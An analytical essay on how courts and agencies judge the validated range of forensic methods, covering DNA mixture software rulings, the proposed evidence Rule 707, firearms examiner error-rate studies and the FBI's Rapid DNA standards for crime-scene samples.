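The laboratory had tested samples that were harder than the one from the pistol. But its validation summary did not mention any mixture in which one person's DNA was both a small share of the total and a small amount. Its supplementary data included such mixtures but left out the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates, so an outsider could not tell how well the software had performed on them. The sample with 10 picograms is also weaker evidence because it came from a crime scene rather than from donors the laboratory had chosen.

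Sutton had several reasons for leaving this gap to the jury. Rule 702, he wrote, does not require "unstinting perfection in presenting test results". The FBI and the 31 laboratories had also tested small contributors, and Gissantaner had produced no study showing that STRmix was unreliable with them. The government had offered more data, but the trial judge declined the offer. If the laboratory didn't have the false-positive rates, the defence could bring that out on cross-examination.

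Sutton also relied on a study that compared DNA mixtures with 300,000 people who had not contributed to them. STRmix correctly excluded about 99% of them, and most of its false inclusions had ratios far below 49 million. Curiel later rejected this type of argument, reasoning that *Daubert* requires judges to examine methods and not conclusions. Sutton's argument seems stronger, because how often false inclusions occur at each size of ratio is a fact about the method. But his argument holds only if the study covered samples like the one in the case.

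Results from other laboratories can only partly make up for the missing tests, because 49 picograms is below the roughly 100 to 150 picograms at which different laboratories' settings gave essentially identical results.

### Can a court trust the 7% but doubt the match?

Sutton found it "puzzling" that the trial judge accepted STRmix's estimate that the smallest contributor supplied 7% of the DNA but doubted what STRmix reported about a contributor that small.

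Someone's genotype is harder to get right than their share of the sample. To estimate the share, the software can combine peak heights from all the loci, so mistakes at a few of them may matter little. To work out the genotype, it has to interpret the small peaks at every locus, and any errors multiply. Similarly, a scanner program may correctly measure how blurred a photograph is and still misread the words in it.

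The 7% estimate doesn't need to be very accurate either. A true share of 4% or 12% would still be far below PCAST's 20%.

The defence also did not need to trust the software. If the 7% figure was right, the government, which had the burden of proof, had to show that STRmix works on samples with such a small contributor. If the figure was badly wrong, STRmix had already misread this sample, which would not help the government either.

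The objection still has some merit, because when a program measures the condition that limits its use, the input check and the result can both be wrong at once. A laboratory can measure how often this happens by making mixtures with known shares of DNA from each contributor and comparing the software's estimates with those shares.

### Error rates and source code in Anderson

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on the gun. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, analysed the laboratory's data and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Bove (2026) wrote for the appeals court in *United States v. Anderson* that TrueAllele was "reliable enough" and that any flaws were a matter for cross-examination.

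He gave considerable weight to the fact that TrueAllele can be tested. He held that being able to test it on mixtures from known donors was enough to decide this factor in the government's favor. Sutton had taken a similar view of STRmix. He noted that *Daubert* asks whether a method "can be (and has been) tested", and said it was unclear what the words in parentheses meant.

Being testable is a very weak sign of reliability, because a program that fails every test is also testable. So is the scanner program on phone photographs, even though nobody has tried it on them. Both judges also said that people had tested the software, and those tests are much better evidence.

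The government cited 42 validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed. Its expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, co-wrote seven of those eight. A 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and the expert put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated the error rate at about one in 146 trillion.

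Nobody has run close to 146 trillion tests, so that last figure must depend on a model's assumptions, and it doesn't include the chance that an analyst enters the wrong number of contributors. Anderson argued that the error rates ignored operators' mistakes. Bove accepted that analysts enter hypotheses about the number of contributors, but answered that "[d]iscretion is not a dealbreaker" and that the defence could use tests to find any error that changed the outcome.

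Tests on known mixtures can show how often analysts make such errors, but not whether an analyst miscounted the contributors to the DNA on this gun, because the true number is unknown. Bove does not give the estimated number either, or Anderson's share of the DNA. He says that one peer-reviewed study included mixtures with up to ten contributors and that the gun's mixture was simpler. If this was the 2020 study by Bauer and colleagues, it included only two mixtures for each number of contributors.

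The best evidence about this particular sample was that Cybergenetics had also run five unaffiliated programs on it and got similar ratios. The comparison of STRmix and TrueAllele showed that programs do not always agree, so their agreement here is informative. It would be less informative if all of them had used the same wrong number of contributors.

Anderson also wanted TrueAllele's source code. The defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and access to a computer running the program with about 27,000 DNA profiles. Its expert testified that software has on average six errors per thousand lines, but he did not connect this to any fault in TrueAllele, even though he had seen some of the code in another case. Bove held that the defence could test the program without the code. This is reasonable on the question of range, because reading the code may reveal a programming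 mistake, but only tests on known mixtures can show how well the model handles a contributor who left eight cells.

Anderson also cited another appeals court's decision that relied on NIST's draft review of mixture interpretation. Bove replied that NIST had removed one of the draft's criticisms from the final version. The final version kept the criticism that there is too little public data for an independent assessment, but he held that reliability under *Daubert* had never depended on such outside review.

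### Exclusion or cross-examination

Cross-examination often doesn't happen. Anderson pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled the TrueAllele result admissible, so no jury heard the challenges that the appeals court thought a jury should hear. When a defendant pleads guilty, the admissibility ruling may be the only time a court tests the evidence.

At trial, a lawyer can point out that a false-positive rate is missing but can't tell the jury what it is. Excluding the DNA evidence puts pressure on those who can measure the rate. Unlike most defendants, SERI and the San Diego laboratory could make more test mixtures to do so.

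If the door handle in *Williams* did have four contributors, exclusion denied the jury a result inside Bullet's range. A strict limit could also keep out results that favour defendants, and Sutton notes that such software has helped to free people from prison. Details that weaken a match may also help the defence, since eight or nine cells could have reached the pistol through objects the roommates shared.

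Exclusion seems the better remedy when there are specific reasons to doubt that a sample is inside the range and nobody has measured what happens if it isn't. Both conditions were met in *Williams* and *Ortiz*. *Gissantaner* is a harder case because the laboratory had run the relevant tests and the dispute was over unreported results. The trial judge could have accepted the government's offer and looked at the figures before ruling.

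Laboratories could avoid much of this problem by testing one contributor beyond their limit. Orrick suggested that if SERI had been able to identify five-person mixtures and had validated Bullet for them, the government might have presented two likelihood ratios, one for four people and one for five. San Diego's computers could not handle six-person analyses, but the laboratory could have made six-person mixtures and analyzed them as five-person ones to test the effect of the mistake Dutra may have made.

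### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, and it's less clear what happens when a non-expert presents a machine's output. Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system and doesn't know how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's starker example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

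In August 2025, the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple instruments such as thermometers. The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing it. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments, and most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

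On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to move the rule forward for now. It did prepare a new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence, ordinarily requires an expert and makes the party give notice. The explanatory note warns of "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers did not intend. It also says judges should consider whether the process has been validated in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". This comes much closer to addressing the validated range than any of the *Daubert* factors.

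The new draft may never become a rule. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The rule would also change little for DNA software, because prosecutors usually present the software's results through an expert, and Rule 702 already applies to experts.

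## What firearms studies show about test design

In the DNA cases, lawyers mostly argued over whether a sample fell inside a laboratory's tested range. With firearms, the main dispute has been over the tests themselves, because the measured error rate depends heavily on how researchers set the problems and score "inconclusive" answers.

### What a firearms examiner claims

When someone fires a gun, its hard metal parts leave marks on the softer metal of the bullet and the cartridge case, the shell that holds the powder. An examiner fires test shots from a suspect's gun and uses a microscope to compare their marks with those on a bullet or cartridge case from the crime scene.

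Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, describes how examiners sort these marks. Class characteristics, such as the number of grooves in the barrel, are shared by every gun of a model. Subclass characteristics are shared by a smaller group, such as guns from one production run. Individual characteristics come from random flaws and wear, and examiners use them to single out one gun. If the class characteristics differ, the examiner eliminates the gun. If they agree, the examiner studies the finer marks and reports an identification, an elimination or one of three grades of inconclusive. Grade A means some agreement, grade B means neither agreement nor disagreement, and grade C means some disagreement.

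The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) requires "sufficient agreement" between the marks for an identification, meaning that the chance that another tool made them is so remote as to be a practical impossibility. PCAST called this standard circular, because the agreement is sufficient whenever the examiner is convinced that it is. No rule sets how many marks must agree. Scott McVeigh, the examiner in *Abruquah*, would not say whether he had ever made an identification from as few as two matching marks. There is also no published standard for telling subclass from individual characteristics, so an examiner could mistake marks shared by a whole production run for those of one gun.

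### When the right gun is always in the set

Many early studies used a closed-set design, in which the gun that fired each questioned item is always among those the examiner can choose from. In one such study, 440 examiners each received 15 questioned bullets and test bullets from ten barrels. Of 6,600 answers, 6,593 were correct, seven were inconclusive and none was wrong.

In a closed-set test, where the gun that fired each bullet is always among the options, an examiner can get a perfect score by matching each bullet to the closest barrel. Each answer also helps with the others, and the director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared the task to a Sudoku puzzle. In an open-set test, as in casework, the gun that fired the bullet may be missing, and choosing the closest barrel would then be an error.

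Suppose an examiner always picks the gun whose marks match most closely, and this pick is correct 99% of the time when the right gun is present. In a closed set, where the right gun is always present, the error rate is 1%. If the right gun is missing from a third of the problems, the error rate rises to 34%, even though the examiner is just as good at comparing marks.

PCAST's counts show how much the design matters:

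| Design | Correct | Inconclusive | False positives | Share inconclusive | False positives among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set (four studies) | 10,205 | 23 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Partly open (Miami-Dade police) | 188 | 138 | 4 | 41.8% | 2.1% |
| Open (Ames Laboratory) | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 33.7% | 1.5% |

PCAST concluded that closed-set studies had understated the rates of both false positives and inconclusive results by more than 100-fold. By these counts, the false-positive rate was 106 times the closed-set rate in the Miami-Dade study and 78 times in the Ames study.

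The ratio is also less meaningful than it looks, because the open-set rows count only problems where the right gun was missing, and a closed set has no such problems. When the right gun was present in the Ames study, only about 1% of answers were inconclusive, which is much closer to the closed-set figure. Closed-set studies never measured how often examiners make the error an innocent suspect has most reason to fear, which is linking a bullet to a gun when the right one is absent.

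### The Ames study and its successors

The Defense Forensic Science Center was dissatisfied with the earlier designs, so it helped fund a study by the Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory with no ties to law enforcement. In this 2014 study, 218 examiners each received 15 separate problems. Each problem had one questioned cartridge case and three that were test-fired from a single gun. The questioned case came from the same gun as the other three in five problems and from a different gun in the other ten. The examiners didn't know these numbers.

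The 22 false positives were 1.5% of the definite answers to non-matching problems, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 2.2%, or 1 in 46. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the average rate describes few individual examiners well.

PCAST found in 2016 that firearms comparison lacked foundational validity, because there was only one well-designed study and PCAST wanted at least two. That study included no bullets, and all its cartridge cases came from 25 new Ruger pistols of one calibre. PCAST held that a study supports conclusions only about the kinds of problems it tests, so this one supported none about bullets from an old revolver.

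In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) report a study in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that would make the comparisons hard. They estimated the false-positive rate at 0.66% for bullets (upper bound 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (upper bound 1.57%).

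Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from used guns. The 1,811 comparisons included five false positives.

False identifications were therefore rare in all three open-set studies, and for cartridge cases PCAST's complaint about having only a single study no longer applies. But PCAST also required results to be repeatable and reproducible. Fader reports that when examiners unknowingly received the same non-matching bullets again, they chose the same category 65% of the time. A second examiner agreed with the first only 31% of the time. Some of those disagreements were between grades of inconclusive, but when the researchers merged identifications with inconclusive grade A and eliminations with grade C, agreement between examiners was still only 49%.

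Examiners' performance also varied with the make of gun. They correctly identified 89.7% of matching bullets from Berettas but only 56.6% from Rugers. The make of gun is therefore an input condition, and average performance on two makes may not predict performance on a third.

The examiners were volunteers, which is another limit. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that the way such studies recruit examiners and handle missing answers prevents them from establishing an error rate for the whole profession. In Monson and colleagues' study, 256 examiners expressed interest but 173 took part. The researchers attributed the difference to the workload, but if weaker examiners were more likely to drop out, the measured error rate is too low.

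### Three ways to score "inconclusive"

Monson and colleagues' examiners gave 2,842 usable answers on bullets that did not come from the gun in question. They made 20 identifications and 961 eliminations, and the other 1,861 answers were inconclusive. On 1,405 matching sets, they made 1,076 identifications and 41 eliminations, with 288 inconclusive answers. The error rate depends on what happens to the inconclusive answers:

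| Inconclusive answers | Error rate, non-matching bullets | Error rate, matching bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as wrong | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 329 of 1,405 (23%) |

Monson and colleagues do not count inconclusive answers as errors. They argue that damage, dirt or hard metal can leave too few marks to support a conclusion, and that an examiner who says so has not made a false claim. David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defence in *Abruquah*, counted them as errors. He put the overall error rate for bullets at 53% and compared it to flipping a coin. This comparison is misleading because a coin would wrongly identify half of the non-matching bullets, while the examiners wrongly identified 0.7%.

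Still, counting every inconclusive answer as correct rewards examiners for avoiding hard problems. The examiners in the study knew they were in one and that "inconclusive" would not count against them. Fader found no evidence that examiners choose "inconclusive" as often in casework, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) acknowledges that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases. If examiners changed one in twenty of those 1,861 inconclusive answers to identifications, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.7% to 4.0%.

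Guyll and colleagues avoid the scoring problem by calculating a likelihood ratio for each possible answer. In Monson and colleagues' bullet data, examiners made an identification for 76.6% of matching sets and 0.7% of non-matching ones, a ratio of about 109. Inconclusive answers were about three times as common for non-matching sets, so they are mild evidence for the defendant. Guyll and colleagues found a corresponding factor of 5.6 for cartridge cases, and they want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

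Grade A is supposed to mean that the marks partly agree. Examiners gave it to 9.0% of matching bullets and 9.4% of non-matching ones, so in this study it provided almost no evidence of whether bullets matched. A juror would probably still take it to mean a near match.

### Who may declare the method valid

PCAST had refused to accept experience and training as proof that a method works. Hair comparison is a good reason to agree, because examiners had not learned of their errors through experience. In a 2002 FBI study, DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs that FBI examiners had found indistinguishable in real cases came from different people.

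A committee of fingerprint specialists compared examiners to doctors, who often treat patients based on experience. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for their benefit, and that the law does not require a doctor's methods to meet the standard for expert testimony.

The firearms committee of the same standards body defended studies that use sets of bullets, because examiners often begin a case by sorting what police found at the scene. This is a fair defence of those studies as tests of sorting, but in court the examiner usually testifies that a bullet came from a particular gun.

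The FBI called PCAST's report "erroneous" and "overbroad", according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). By January 2021, several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony, and the Department of Justice had published an unsigned statement against the report. The Department had earlier found no further studies for PCAST to review. In the statement, it argued that examiners compare patterns by eye rather than measuring them, so PCAST was wrong to apply the standards of measurement science. It also objected that no authority requires a study to meet all six of PCAST's design criteria, and that Rule 702 allows expert testimony based on experience. Under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, each laboratory decides how to validate its methods.

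The Department has a point about the six criteria, since the drug and device guidance that PCAST cited allows other study designs. But a developer who uses another design under that guidance must still meet the regulator's legal requirements, whereas a crime laboratory working to ISO 17025 chooses both the requirements and the test. The argument about measurement matters less, because researchers can count how many identifications are wrong whether or not anyone measured anything.

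The Innocence Project wrote in a letter (2021) that the statement misrepresented basic scientific principles. That June, Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), made on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the Department to retract the statement.

### Limiting the conclusion instead of the gun

In 2012, police in Maryland found Kobina Abruquah's roommate shot dead and recovered a Taurus revolver that Abruquah said was his. A firearms examiner told the jury that four bullets and a bullet fragment from the scene had been fired from that revolver. In June 2023, Maryland's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the examiner should not have said this without qualification, and it ordered a new trial. The majority held that the evidence before the trial court supported testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent or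 inconsistent with the gun, but no stronger claim.

Neither Ames study included a Taurus revolver, and Fader noted that the court knew little about whether one would be as easy to identify as a Beretta or as hard as a Ruger. He also doubted that the studies reflected casework. One of the state's experts had testified that a second examiner checks every identification, and that in decades of work he had never seen the two disagree. Given how often examiners disagreed in the study, this suggested that the second check, which isn't blind, was not an independent test.

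The ruling restricts what an examiner may conclude but not which inputs they may examine. This is convenient for judges, who don't have to decide whether a Taurus is enough like a tested gun, but it discards information. In Monson and colleagues' bullet data, examiners failed to exclude the gun in 97% of matching sets and 66% of non-matching ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An identification had a ratio of about 109. If examiners could say only that a gun "could not be excluded", a court couldn't tell whether they had made an identification.

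When studies cover the type of gun, jurors would learn more from PCAST's approach of reporting the measured error rate alongside the identification. No measured rate exists for an untested revolver, so a weaker conclusion is easier to defend. AFTE, the examiners' association, also complains in its response to the decision that the court was vague about what counts as "unqualified" testimony. The complaint seems fair, since the court did not settle whether an identification accompanied by an error rate would be acceptable.

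Courts elsewhere have set different limits on what examiners may say. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes an earlier ruling in Washington, D.C., that let an examiner say at most that the gun could not be excluded. In August 2025, a Maryland appeals court approved testimony in that form under *Abruquah* (Mealey's, 2025, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*).

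Federal judges have allowed more. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a U.S. District Court admitted an examiner's opinion but required her to follow the Justice Department's standard wording. The Department's rules let examiners name a source but forbid them to claim absolute certainty or a zero error rate. In October 2025, Mealey's reported that a federal judge in Florida had let an examiner testify to a potential match in a murder trial.

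### Software that compares bullets

PCAST's preferred solution was to replace the examiner's judgement with software that scores how similar two scans are. A fixed program gives the same score every time it compares the same scans, which would remove one source of disagreement among examiners. PCAST cited an early test of 90 cartridge cases from ten pistol slides, in which the scores for same-gun pairs did not overlap with those for different-gun pairs.

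*Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons* (2025) presents a tool that helps examiners see how a comparison algorithm reached its result. The researchers tried it on 3,120 scans and found a mistake in how they had cleaned the data. This is useful because an algorithm can return a normal-looking score for a badly prepared scan. However, this finding about the tool does not provide an error rate for casework.

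The scans came from 520 bullets but only 13 barrels, ten of them made consecutively. The bullets can form about 135,000 pairs, but the barrels can form only 78, much as the early DNA studies used many mixtures from four donors. Consecutively made barrels are a hard test of whether software can tell similar guns apart. To learn how it performs on the guns that police recover, researchers would need many more barrels, including worn ones, and bullets damaged on impact.

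## Rapid DNA machines and crime-scene samples

In the DNA and firearms disputes, judges usually considered a method's limits after an examiner had used it on the evidence. With Rapid DNA machines, which turn a swab into a DNA profile in about 90 minutes, the FBI set limits first. It restricted the machines to cheek swabs from known people, and in July 2025 it began allowing profiles from some crime-scene samples into the national database. Several states had already started using the machines on such samples for their own searches.

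### From swab to profile without an analyst

An officer puts the swab into a single-use cartridge and loads it into the machine. Promega's *Rapid DNA Technology* describes a model made by the company ANDE. Its cartridge holds everything needed to purify the DNA, copy it and separate the copies by length. Software called an expert system then reads the peaks and produces a profile. A laboratory follows much the same steps, but the machine's results don't need an analyst's review unless the software flags a problem.

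The FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026) defines Rapid DNA analysis as the fully automated processing of a mouth swab from a known person, so the permitted input is part of the definition. The swab contains many fresh cells from one person. The FBI puts the success rate at about 85% to 90%, and when a run fails, police can usually take another swab.

A crime-scene stain may be irreplaceable, and nobody knows beforehand how much DNA it holds or how many people it came from. According to FBI slides from ISHI (2023), a conference on human identification, more than half of the crime-scene samples that laboratories analyse are mixtures.

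A laboratory also measures the DNA before copying it and can store what is left over. A Rapid DNA machine can use up the whole swab. Any estimate of the amount of DNA comes from the run itself, so the sample may be gone before anyone learns that it was unsuitable.

In an early field test in Costa Rica and Nepal, reported in *Utilizing DNA analysis to combat the world wide plague*, rapid DNA analysis produced full profiles from 18 of 19 cheek swabs but only 7 of 31 swabs of objects such as bottles, glasses and cigarette butts.

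### Cheek swabs first

The Rapid DNA Act became law on 18 August 2017. Until then, only a trained scientist in an accredited laboratory could produce a profile for the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), which links local, state and national DNA databases. The Act let the FBI's director set standards for accepting profiles straight from a machine. That November, the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors (ASCLD, 2017) supported entering profiles in the database only if each came from a single known person.

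The FBI's rules for booking stations, where police process people they have arrested, took effect on 1 September 2020. Its *Standards for Operation of Rapid DNA Booking Systems* (2020) describes the machines as designed for arrestees' cheek swabs. According to a timeline by Hares (2022), who worked on the programme at the FBI, the bureau approved one machine for booking stations in February 2021 and a second on 1 July 2021. The two were ANDE's 6C Series G and the RapidHIT ID, now a Thermo Fisher product.

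Booking stations have two input checks. Police must confirm the arrestee's identity, for example by fingerprint, when they take the swab. The machines also reject any cartridge not made for booking. The cartridge check doesn't test the swab inside, so it relies on officers to put in the right kind of sample.

The FBI kept crime-scene samples out of the national database during this period. In July 2020, an FBI task group, the US working group SWGDAM and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published a joint position with five requirements for improved machines and supporting data. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator supports that position in *Methods employing rapid DNA devices*.

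### What happened with real bloodstains

Dutch police tried an older machine, the RapidHIT 200, on samples from 47 real cases in 2020 and 2021. *Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples* (De Roo, Mapes and colleagues, 2023) reports that technicians split most of the swabs in two, ran one half in the machine and sent the other to the national forensic laboratory. A profile counted as "good" if the Dutch database would accept it.

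| Sample | Good profiles, machine | Good profiles, laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 44 of 97 (45%) | 92 of 97 (95%) |
| Saliva | 2 of 25 (8%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Cigarette butts | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Cheek swabs from known people | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The machine and laboratory figures for cigarettes are not directly comparable, because the machine received a swab of each butt while the laboratory tested the filter paper itself. As evidence came in during the experiment, the team narrowed the range of cases it accepted, excluding those where the only trace was a cigarette butt.

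The manufacturer said the machine could produce a full profile from a quarter of a microlitre of blood on a cotton swab, or 5 to 10 nanograms of DNA. In the real cases, it produced good profiles fairly consistently (87% of the time) only with about 75 nanograms or more. The comparison is rough because it assumes both halves of a swab held the same amount of DNA, but so large a gap suggests that the manufacturer's figure did not hold for stains from real crime scenes.

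The machine led to a possible donor in 25 of the 47 cases. The laboratory found a possible donor in nine more cases, and police would have missed those nine if they had relied on the machine alone.

Some of the machine's other failures were harder to notice:

- Four samples appeared to come from one person, but the laboratory found DNA from two or more.
- Six profiles had one or two wrongly read markers, although none of these led to a false identification.
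- In one run, an empty lane produced an almost complete profile of an unknown man. The team compared it with databases and with the cartridge maker's staff but never found the source.

The four missed mixtures matter most for any rule that limits the machine to single-person samples. The machine gave single-person profiles for 73 traces, so if these four were among them, about one in 18 of those profiles was misleading. A stain with a lot of a victim's blood and a little of the attacker's could look like a sample from the victim alone. As when analysts undercount contributors, the error makes a sample that the rule excludes appear to be allowed.

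### The study behind the new standards

The RapidHIT 200 is obsolete, and results from it can't be applied directly to later equipment. Both manufacturers developed new cartridges for crime-scene samples, and the FBI began studying them in August 2023. The FBI bought pre-commercial versions. *Rapid DNA Crime Scene Sample Multi-Laboratory Evaluation Project* (Hares, 2025) describes how six outside laboratories tested each product. NIST made the samples from counted cells, so the researchers knew how much DNA each sample contained.

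In *Results of the 2023 Rapid DNA Multi-Laboratory Study*, Romsos, Moreno and Hares (2024) tested Thermo Fisher's RapidINTEL Plus cartridge with 18 amounts of DNA, from 102.4 nanograms (roughly 15,500 cells) down to 0.025 nanograms (four cells). They also tested mixtures of DNA from two and three people. Analysts interpreted every result by hand, so the study supports using the machine with an analyst but not on its own.

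*Results from Rapid DNA Multi-Laboratory Study Published* (O'Brien, 2025) compares the two products. RapidINTEL Plus consistently gave full profiles from about a third as much DNA as ANDE's cartridge needed. Its peaks were also better balanced. When a person has two different alleles at a locus, their peaks should be about equally high. The average ratio of the lower peak to the higher was 0.75 for RapidINTEL Plus and 0.5 for ANDE's cartridge. At a ratio of 0.5, one peak is twice as high as the other, which can make it hard to tell one person's DNA from a mixture of two people's.

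O'Brien also reports consistent results between laboratories. The study is good evidence about how the amount of DNA affects the machines, but counted cells are a cleaner input than saliva on a bottle or blood on a dirty floor. The study aimed to find the limits of the technology, through sensitivity and mixture tests, and to measure differences between instruments, not to survey the materials police collect.

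### Six conditions and a list of objects

The FBI's new standards took effect on 1 July 2025. A crime-scene profile from a Rapid DNA machine can enter or search CODIS only if it meets six conditions:

- The machine operates under the accreditation of a CODIS laboratory, even if it stands in a police station.
- The sample went through the machine on or after 1 July 2025, under the new standards.
- The FBI's national database programme has approved the cartridge for crime-scene samples.
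- The laboratory has validated the method for that cartridge.
- Qualified laboratory staff have interpreted and reviewed the data.
- The sample comes from a crime scene and is thought to be the perpetrator's.

SWGDAM's *QAS 2025 Guidance Document* (2025) requires two independent assessments of each profile, and they must agree. For cheek swabs, the FBI's approval of a machine replaces the laboratory's own validation. For crime-scene samples, each laboratory must run its own tests, which must include the sample types it will routinely process. As with probabilistic genotyping, none of the six conditions sets a minimum success rate or a maximum error rate.

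Police can't measure a stain's DNA before loading it into the machine, so the guidance relies on the type of sample instead. It lists blood, undiluted semen, drinking containers, chewing gum and some heavily handled areas of clothing as good candidates. Swabs from guns, drug bags, car door handles and public surfaces may be unsuitable. All four disputed samples in the federal rulings came from a gun or a car door handle.

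These are recommendations, and a laboratory's own validation decides the final list. Other limits are firmer. Bones and sexual assault kits need preparation by laboratory staff, so a partner police agency can't process them on its own. A laboratory may interpret mixtures only if it has validated the machine for that use and defined the limits. A laboratory that chooses not to interpret mixtures must still test the machine on them so that its analysts can recognise one. In *FBI Approves Rapid DNA Workflow for CODIS*, Nott also lists partial profiles and contaminated evidence among the samples less likely to qualify.

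Drinking containers are the most doubtful entry on the list of good candidates. In the Costa Rica and Nepal test, only 3 of 13 bottles and glasses gave a full profile, and the Dutch machine did badly on saliva. The newer cartridge may do much better, but a laboratory would have to test it on real containers to find out.

The standards did not open the database immediately, because the FBI still had not approved any cartridge for crime-scene use on 1 May 2026. HSToday's *FBI Approves Thermo Fisher Scientific's Rapid DNA Crime Scene Profiles* reports that RapidINTEL Plus then became the first approved cartridge. On 20 July, the sheriff's office in Marion County, Florida, processed its first two pieces of evidence as a partner of the state laboratory, and one produced a database hit the next day. WFTV's *Marion County reports first nationwide rapid DNA forensic match* (2026) describes this as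 the first such result in the country. The office was unusually well prepared. Forensic Magazine's *Florida Sheriff's Office First to Receive Result via Rapid DNA System* reports that the office had its own DNA screening laboratory and had worked with the state on the programme since January 2025.

### Searches outside the national database

A profile that fails any of the six conditions can't enter CODIS, but this does little to deter a police force that wants to search its own database.

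When the FBI announced the new standards in January 2025, at least seven states already had programmes that compared Rapid DNA profiles from crime scenes with a state index. Forensic Magazine's *Rapid DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS* lists Arizona, Connecticut, Kentucky, Missouri, New Jersey, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. Oklahoma's programme has since reached local police. The Durant Democrat's *Rapid DNA machine for law enforcement unveiled* (2026) reports that a site opened at Durant's police department in May 2026, in partnership with the state bureau of investigation.

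Some police departments also keep local DNA databases. The trade site Go Law Enforcement says departments can use them to link suspects to burglaries and other property crimes before they get out on bail, and that federal funding can cover equipment and supplies for up to three years.

The FBI has offered advice on using Rapid DNA machines with crime-scene samples since 2019. It suggests collecting two swabs, running one in the machine for leads and sending the other to a laboratory, and using only the laboratory's result in court or in CODIS. A second swab of the same spot, however, may pick up too little DNA for the machine, which is less sensitive than laboratory methods. In its guidance, SWGDAM therefore prefers holding the two swabs together and collecting with both at once. The Policing Project warns in *Regulating Rapid DNA* that without regulation, agencies may skip the procedures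 that make results reliable, and that this risk is greatest with crime-scene samples.

### Widening or erosion of scope?

Supporters mainly cite speed. Marion County had been waiting an average of 170 days for DNA results in violent crimes and 466 days in non-violent ones. Texas reported a lead in a 2024 case eight days after agencies in its pilot began submitting samples, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Rapid DNA Pilot Program Produces "Hit" Days After Going Live* (2026). Quick hits show that the process can produce leads, but not how many profiles the machines miss or get wrong.

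The machine may also account for less of the time saved than it seems. In the Dutch study, police using it identified someone after 2 days on average, compared with 66 days by the regular route. But 45 of those 66 days passed before the samples left for the laboratory, and the cases in the experiment got priority. De Roo and colleagues conclude that better organisation could achieve much of the gain. The machine should help more where the delay is in the laboratory itself, though analysts still have to review every profile intended for CODIS.

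Backlogs are a better argument for using Rapid DNA machines at booking stations than for using them on crime-scene samples. Kimery (2026) reports in *FBI clears 1.8 million sample DNA backlog* that the bureau cleared the backlog while expanding Rapid DNA at busy booking sites. Those sites process cheek swabs, the input for which there is the best evidence that the machines work.

Critics worry about consumed samples, mixtures and the absence of an expert. Mapes, Stoel and colleagues explain in *Decision support for using mobile Rapid DNA analysis at the crime scene* that the device uses up the sample and is less sensitive than a laboratory, so police may lose evidence that a laboratory could have read. The FBI therefore requires enough material for a second analysis. The concern about experts does not apply to crime-scene profiles in CODIS, because laboratory staff must interpret all of them.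 Nott's concern that investigators will trust a fast preliminary result too much is harder to address with a rule about samples.

The national extension to crime-scene samples appears to have been backed by validation. The joint position came first, followed by new cartridges, a multi-laboratory study, standards and approval of one product. The FBI also gave up full automation for crime-scene samples, so the method it permits is the one the study tested. The weak point is the range of materials, which depends on how thoroughly each laboratory validates the method itself.

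The state and local programmes are harder to judge as a group. A state laboratory that tested its machine on bloodstains before searching its own index has properly widened the range of samples the machine can be used on, whatever the national rules were at the time. Scope would clearly have eroded if a police department bought a machine for cheek swabs and then used it on swabs from door handles without first testing it on such samples.

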